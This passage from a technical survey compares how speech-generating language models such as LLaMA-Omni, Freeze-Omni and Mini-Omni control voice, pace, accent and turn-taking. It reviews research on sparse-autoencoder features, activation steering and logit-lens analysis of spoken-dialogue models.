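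LLaMA-Omni's vocoder sets the pace by predicting durations, so a "speak slowly" direction found in Llama would probably change the wording more than the tempo. Multiplying the predicted durations by 1.25 would slow the voice without any interpretability tool. Freeze-Omni's speech decoder sets the pace by how many codec tokens it uses for each word. At 40 tokens per second, a word lasts 0.4 seconds with 16 tokens and 0.5 seconds with 20. Mini-Omni's pace also depends on the number of frames per word, but its backbone chooses that number.

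### A reading of the text, or more than that

On one view, all of this is only reading aloud text that the model has already generated. Xie and Wu compare their audio generation to an online text-to-speech system. Batch parallel decoding supports the comparison, because the voice there seems to follow text from a second run.

The training data also favour this view. All three teams produced spoken answers by giving written ones to a speech synthesiser. As the papers describe the process, the synthesiser worked from the answer alone. In the training data, the sound of an answer $A$ therefore depends on the spoken question $X$ only through the answer's text $T$:

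$$p(A\mid T,X)=p(A\mid T)$$

Training on such data doesn't reward a model for adapting its voice to a sad or hurried question, even where the table shows a path. Synthetic speech also limits the range of styles. If the synthesiser never laughs or hesitates, the model has no examples of either to learn from.

Even on this view, the hidden state can help a streaming decoder choose its intonation before a sentence is complete. But in an experiment on Freeze-Omni, more capacity for processing the text helped the decoder more than access to the backbone's hidden states, and combining the two helped most. Wang and colleagues inserted two extra transformer layers between the text embeddings and the speech decoder. With the decoder sampling from the two most probable tokens, the character error rate was 2.75% with these layers alone, 3.65% with the hidden-state prefix alone and 1.69% with both. The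 test measured only whether the words were intelligible, so it doesn't show whether the prefix affects intonation.

The other view is that the added parts themselves determine some features of the speech. The probability $p(A\mid T)$ covers many possible recordings, since a person can read "I see" with interest, boredom or suspicion. LLaMA-Omni always takes the most probable unit label, so identical hidden states give identical units. Freeze-Omni samples its codec tokens, so it can read the same text in different ways from identical hidden states. Tools applied to the text head could not explain this variation, but one could measure it by fixing the text, generating the speech 20 times, and comparing pitch and duration across the recordings.

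According to the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), a later model called LUCY builds on Mini-Omni's architecture and produces more emotionally expressive speech. The limited style of these systems therefore does not necessarily come from their architecture.

### Features for laughter, gender and pace

The best evidence for the second view comes from text-to-speech systems, which are given the words and control only the delivery. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin et al., 2026) studies CosyVoice3-0.5B. Its language model is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is also the starting point for LLaMA-Omni 2's speech decoder and a close relative of Mini-Omni's backbone. The language model takes text and a voice sample and generates 25 speech tokens per second, which two other networks turn into sound.

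Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers, using about 250 million tokens. Each SAE has 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. They classified each feature by the 20 positions where it was most active. They called it an audio feature if at least 80% of those positions were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise.

The proportions of audio, text and mixed features changed with depth. At layer 12, 47.3% of the features were mixed. At layer 20, 74.3% were audio features and only 4.1% were mixed. In the final layer, 83.1% were text features, which is odd because the next step is to select a speech token. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the state returns to a format closer to the text vocabulary. They also note that the sequences sampled at that layer were much shorter and contained relatively more text, so the sample may partly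 explain the reversal.

Gemini 3.0 Pro named the features from the text around the active token, a one-second audio clip, or both. Some labels were as specific as the sound /k/, the spoken ending "-ing", or the word "British" in a description of a speaker's accent. One mixed feature responded to the word "middle" whether it was written or spoken.

Koriagin and colleagues then tested whether a label could distinguish new examples of its feature from examples of other features. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a true example ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. At layer 20, labels scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed features. Most descriptions of audio features are weak, though the best scored 1.0. The researchers warn that Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so a mistake it makes consistently would raise the score. They call for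 human raters and a different scoring model.

The steering results don't depend on Gemini's scores. At each speech position, the program encodes the hidden state $h$ as SAE features $z$, changes the selected ones, and decodes the result:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,(s\odot\bar Z),\qquad \hat h'=W_{\text{dec}}z'+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, $s$ selects the features and the direction of the change, and $\bar Z$ contains each feature's typical activation. The new vector $\hat h'$ replaces the original state, while the text positions stay unchanged.

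Koriagin and colleagues applied this at layer 20, using 40 voices that each read 10 texts. Raising one feature increased the average probability of laughter, measured by a separate classifier, from 0.015 to 0.791. Changing another feature in one direction raised the probability that the speaker was male from 0.629 to 0.944, and changing it in the other direction lowered the probability to 0.063. A third feature lengthened the speech from an average of 3.96 seconds to 10.57, or shortened it to 2.75. They report that the spoken words stayed the same when the pace changed.

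So laughter, the apparent sex of the speaker and the pace can all change inside a language model without any change to the written input. Mini-Omni is the most likely of the three systems to have similar features, because its backbone also generates the audio tokens that describe a voice. But CosyVoice3 learned to imitate many speakers from recorded samples, and a model trained mainly on one or two assistant voices has little reason to represent a speaker's sex as an adjustable property. In LLaMA-Omni, even if such features exist, the vocoder stands between them and the listener. Koriagin and colleagues also studied only one small model, and their paper gives its depth as 28 layers in one place and 24 in another. (Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24.)

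### Readable everywhere, adjustable in the middle

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, looked at pace alone, in three text-to-speech systems and without SAEs. They took 500 recordings by 39 speakers and used a standard audio algorithm to make a slow and a fast copy of each. The algorithm keeps the pitch and timbre, so the three versions differ almost only in tempo. They passed all of them through each system and averaged the hidden states for slow, original and fast speech, giving $\mu_-$, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_+$. The direction for pace and a state's position along it are

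$$\hat v=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert},\qquad s(h)=(h-\mu_0)\cdot\hat v$$

Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount at every step. Verdini and colleagues also tried clamping, which moves the state to a chosen position on the line and stops there:

$$h\leftarrow h+k\Delta\,\hat v\quad\text{(adding)}\qquad\qquad h\leftarrow h+\big(k\Delta-s(h)\big)\hat v\quad\text{(clamping)}$$

The constant $\Delta$ is half the distance between the slow and fast averages, and $k$ sets the strength. Suppose the target $k\Delta$ is 2 and the state is already at 1.5. Adding $k\Delta$ moves the state to 3.5, while clamping sets it to 2. The difference grows over a long answer because each steered token becomes part of the input for the next one.

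This table shows what happened when they asked for a strong slow-down ($k=-2$):

| System | Steering | Words per second | Word error rate | Recordings that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | – |
| | Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 92% |
| | Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | – |
| | Adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 25% |
| | Clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0% |
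| CosyVoice2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | – |
| | Adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0% |
| | Clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0% |

Clamping sometimes does worse than adding. For a moderate speed-up on a public test of 1,088 sentences, clamping raised CosyVoice2's word error rate from 2.4% to 17.6%, while adding raised it to 4.2%. Across both methods, the three systems produced speech at 0.68 to 0.77 times the normal pace when the target was 0.75, and at 1.21 to 1.33 times when the target was 1.25.

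Speech quality remained good at moderate settings. In 800 comparisons, 36 listeners preferred the clamped speech 48.2% of the time and an ordinary recording stretched to the same tempo 40.8% of the time, with no difference in the rest. The tests covered only English. The method also requires changing one property of a recording without changing the others, and no equally clean transformation exists for emotion.

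A probe could tell slow speech from fast at nearly every layer of all three systems, but steering had almost no effect in the early layers, worked best near the middle, and weakened again towards the output. This is the most important result for interpretability, because a researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy could easily pick one where changing the state has almost no effect. Koriagin and colleagues changed CosyVoice3's pace at layer 20, well past the middle, but they used a different kind of edit and possibly a much stronger one.

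Mini-Omni is convenient for trying this because it finishes the text long before the audio. A researcher could start steering once the text is complete, when the written answer can no longer change. Clamping would be the safer method to try first, since the model takes its audio tokens back as input. In Freeze-Omni, a researcher would steer the speech decoder, which has only four layers and so offers little choice of depth.

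### Accent in codec tokens

Codec tokens also differ in how they store properties of the voice. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied accent in four codecs. EnCodec and DAC learned mainly to reproduce sound. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer also learned to imitate the features of speech models such as HuBERT, which makes their tokens more phonetic.

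For each recording, they averaged the codec's quantised vectors over time and passed the result through an SAE. A simple classifier then had to tell American from British speakers, or American speakers from those of other regions. They measured how much accuracy the sparse features lost compared with the codec's original vector:

$$\Delta F1=F1_{\text{SAE}}-F1_{\text{original}}$$

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score. A $\Delta F1$ near zero means that a few features at a time can hold most of what the codec encodes about accent. On American against British speech, the original vectors scored 79.7% for DAC and 92.4% for SpeechTokenizer, yet DAC lost the least in 13 of 16 SAE settings. So the codec with the most information about accent is not always the one whose information is easiest to separate. On the other comparison, SpeechTokenizer lost the least in 14 of 16 settings.

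Wang, Feng and colleagues then split the SAE's output into which features were active and how strongly. In one of the sparsest settings, DAC lost 5.0 points when the classifier received only the strengths and 9.8 when it received only the identities of the active features. The two phonetic codecs showed the reverse, losing 7 to 8 points with the identities alone and 24 to 39 with the strengths alone. In phonetic codecs, an accent mostly changes which features are active, perhaps because speakers with different accents use different speech sounds.

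Bitrate also mattered. In the same setting, EnCodec lost 7.3 points at 1.5 kilobits per second, 17.3 at 6 and 17.8 at 12. SNAC's speech version runs at about 1 kilobit per second (82 tokens of 12 bits) and Freeze-Omni's codec, TiCodec, at 0.4. If the pattern holds for them, accent should be comparatively easy to separate in both. But the study tested neither codec, and compared bitrates only within EnCodec. It also didn't alter any features to see whether the accent changed. The method averages over time, so it can't show when an accent is audible or track pronunciation through a sentence.

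### Changing from speaking to listening

Turn-taking is harder to locate than voice or pace because it depends on the audio the model receives while it is generating speech. At each step, a full-duplex model typically takes in a slice of the user's audio and its own previous tokens, then generates a text token and new audio tokens.

Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, used the logit lens to see which side of the conversation such a model is following. They worked mainly with PersonaPlex, a model whose steps each cover about 80 milliseconds. From the hidden state $h^{(t)}$ at step $t$, they computed two affinity scores:

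$$S_{\text{gen}}(t)=\tfrac12\Big(P(m^{(t)}_{\text{audio}}\mid h^{(t)})+P(m^{(t)}_{\text{text}}\mid h^{(t)})\Big),\qquad S_{\text{perc}}(t)=P(u^{(t+1)}_{\text{audio}}\mid h^{(t)})$$

Here $m$ stands for the model's own tokens and $u$ for the user's. The first score is high when the state predicts the model's upcoming speech, and the second is high when it predicts the next sound from the user. Both use only the first audio codebook, which carries most of the spoken content.

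In ordinary turns, $S_{\text{perc}}$ stayed high in the intermediate layers while the user spoke and fell when the user stopped, and $S_{\text{gen}}$ then rose. The intermediate layers also predicted the user's words. For example, after "their" in a question about "their pros and cons", the lens showed "pro". The final layers mostly predicted the model's own output, which was silence while the user spoke, so a researcher who looked only at those layers would miss how closely the model was tracking the user's speech.

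This pattern broke when the user interrupted PersonaPlex. $S_{\text{perc}}$ stayed low for 7 or 8 steps, or about 0.6 seconds. $S_{\text{gen}}$ stayed high for about 20 steps, compared with about 5 when the model had been silent. Chang and colleagues call this delay "state inertia".

To find out whether the delay matters, the researchers wrote 100 questions, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", that a model can't answer sensibly if it misses the first word. They asked each question once while the model was silent and once as an interruption. In a third condition, they interrupted and added a steering vector at one layer over three steps, with decreasing strength. The vector was the average state during listening minus the average state during speaking.

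| Model | Correct: silent | Correct: interrupted | Correct: steered | Names first word: silent | Names first word: interrupted | Names first word: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 49% | 28% | 45% | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| Moshi | 43% | 22% | 34% | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 10% | 3% | 17% | 29% | 16% | 24% |

The correctness scores are limited evidence because half of the statements are true. A model that agreed with everything would score about 50%, and PersonaPlex scored only 49% without any interruption. The share of answers that name the first word is better evidence that the model heard it. Attention to the start of the interruption also recovered after steering, which fits the explanation.

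Chang and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength for PersonaPlex using the same benchmark on which they report results, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. Steering made no clear difference on Full-Duplex-Bench, where interruptions often begin with a phrase such as "Hold on". The method also needs a separate detector to detect when the user starts speaking, and frequent false alarms that triggered steering made the answers worse.

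Like these models, Mini-Omni generates text and audio in parallel and feeds both back into the same network. One could compute a version of $S_{\text{gen}}$ from its eight heads, after allowing for the delay between them. But Mini-Omni receives the question before it answers, so it has no stream of user audio while it speaks. It also takes speech as continuous vectors and has no head trained to predict them, so $S_{\text{perc}}$ is undefined, and Mini-Omni can't show state inertia in this form.

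LLaMA-Omni doesn't determine when to speak either. It receives a finished recording from the program, and the backbone starts its answer. A probe of Llama's hidden states might find information related to turn-taking, but that information wouldn't affect when LLaMA-Omni speaks.

Freeze-Omni splits the turn-taking decision between its external detector and the classifier on the backbone's final state. One copy of the model can process an interruption while another is still answering, so the delay in PersonaPlex, where one network has to do both jobs at once, is a poor guide to Freeze-Omni's behaviour. Freeze-Omni could still lose the first word of an interruption, because audio reaches the model only after the detector responds. Unless the program keeps a short buffer, a late response would cut off the start of the sentence, and steering Qwen2 could not recover it.

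### Speaking without written text

Several of the limits above arise because all three teams chose to generate text alongside the speech and use it to guide the sound. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards True Speech-to-Speech Models Without Text Guidance*, argue that the text is a bottleneck. It takes time to generate, and laughter or a hesitation has no natural written form, which limits what the voice can express if the words must come first.

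Zhao and colleagues' model starts from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Text and speech share the first 32. The network then splits into two four-layer branches, one predicting text tokens and the other speech tokens. The idea for the split came from an earlier 28-layer speech model, in which the hidden states for a spoken sentence and its transcript became more alike over the first 11 layers or so and less alike over the last few. Zhao and colleagues first trained the speech parts with the text model frozen, then trained everything together on the same speech with some added text. They used about 4 million hours of audio, far more than any of the three systems in this comparison used.

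The preprint version, *MOSS-Speech* (2025), gives separate accuracy scores for written and spoken answers to the same spoken questions. The main comparison is with GLM-4-Voice, a 2024 speech model that alternates between pieces of text and speech.

| Model | Llama Questions: written | Llama Questions: spoken | TriviaQA: written | TriviaQA: spoken | Web Questions: written | Web Questions: spoken |
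|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Speech, no text guidance | 77.3% | 63.7% | 45.2% | 28.8% | 45.9% | 36.7% |
| GLM-4-Voice, with text guidance | 74.3% | 65.7% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 39.2% | 38.3% |

MOSS-Speech shows that a model can speak without text, and on two of the three sets its spoken answers come close to those of GLM-4-Voice. Moshi, by comparison, scored only 21.0% on Llama Questions without text guidance and 62.3% with it. On TriviaQA, however, MOSS-Speech loses 16.4 points when it speaks instead of writing, while GLM-4-Voice loses 2.7, so MOSS-Speech seems able to write many answers that it can't yet say. Mispronounced names can lower any spoken score, but they should affect both models, so they are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

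Its text ability also declined, with the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 76.6% for Qwen3-8B to 67.2% after speech training. The split and the frozen first stage both reduced the loss. A version with neither scored 61.0%, one with only the split scored 62.1%, and one with both scored 66.5%.

There is much less evidence for greater expressiveness. MOSS-Speech scored 4.37 for naturalness on UTMOS, against 4.25 for GLM-4-Voice, but the evaluation did not test laughter, hesitation or emotion. Removing the text removes one limit on expression, but others remain. The main training data for spoken answers are again synthetic and use one assistant voice, although a second synthesiser added conversations in other styles. The encoder was trained only on speech recognition and outputs 175 bits per second, so its speech tokens may carry little information about delivery.

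It also removes the written answer that an interpretability researcher would normally compare with the audio. MOSS-Speech may offer a partial substitute, because its two branches start from the same shared state. A researcher could pass the state that produces a spoken word through the text branch and see which written word it outputs, as a kind of logit lens with four extra layers. But the text branch learned to continue text, so at a speech position it might predict the next word instead of the one being spoken.
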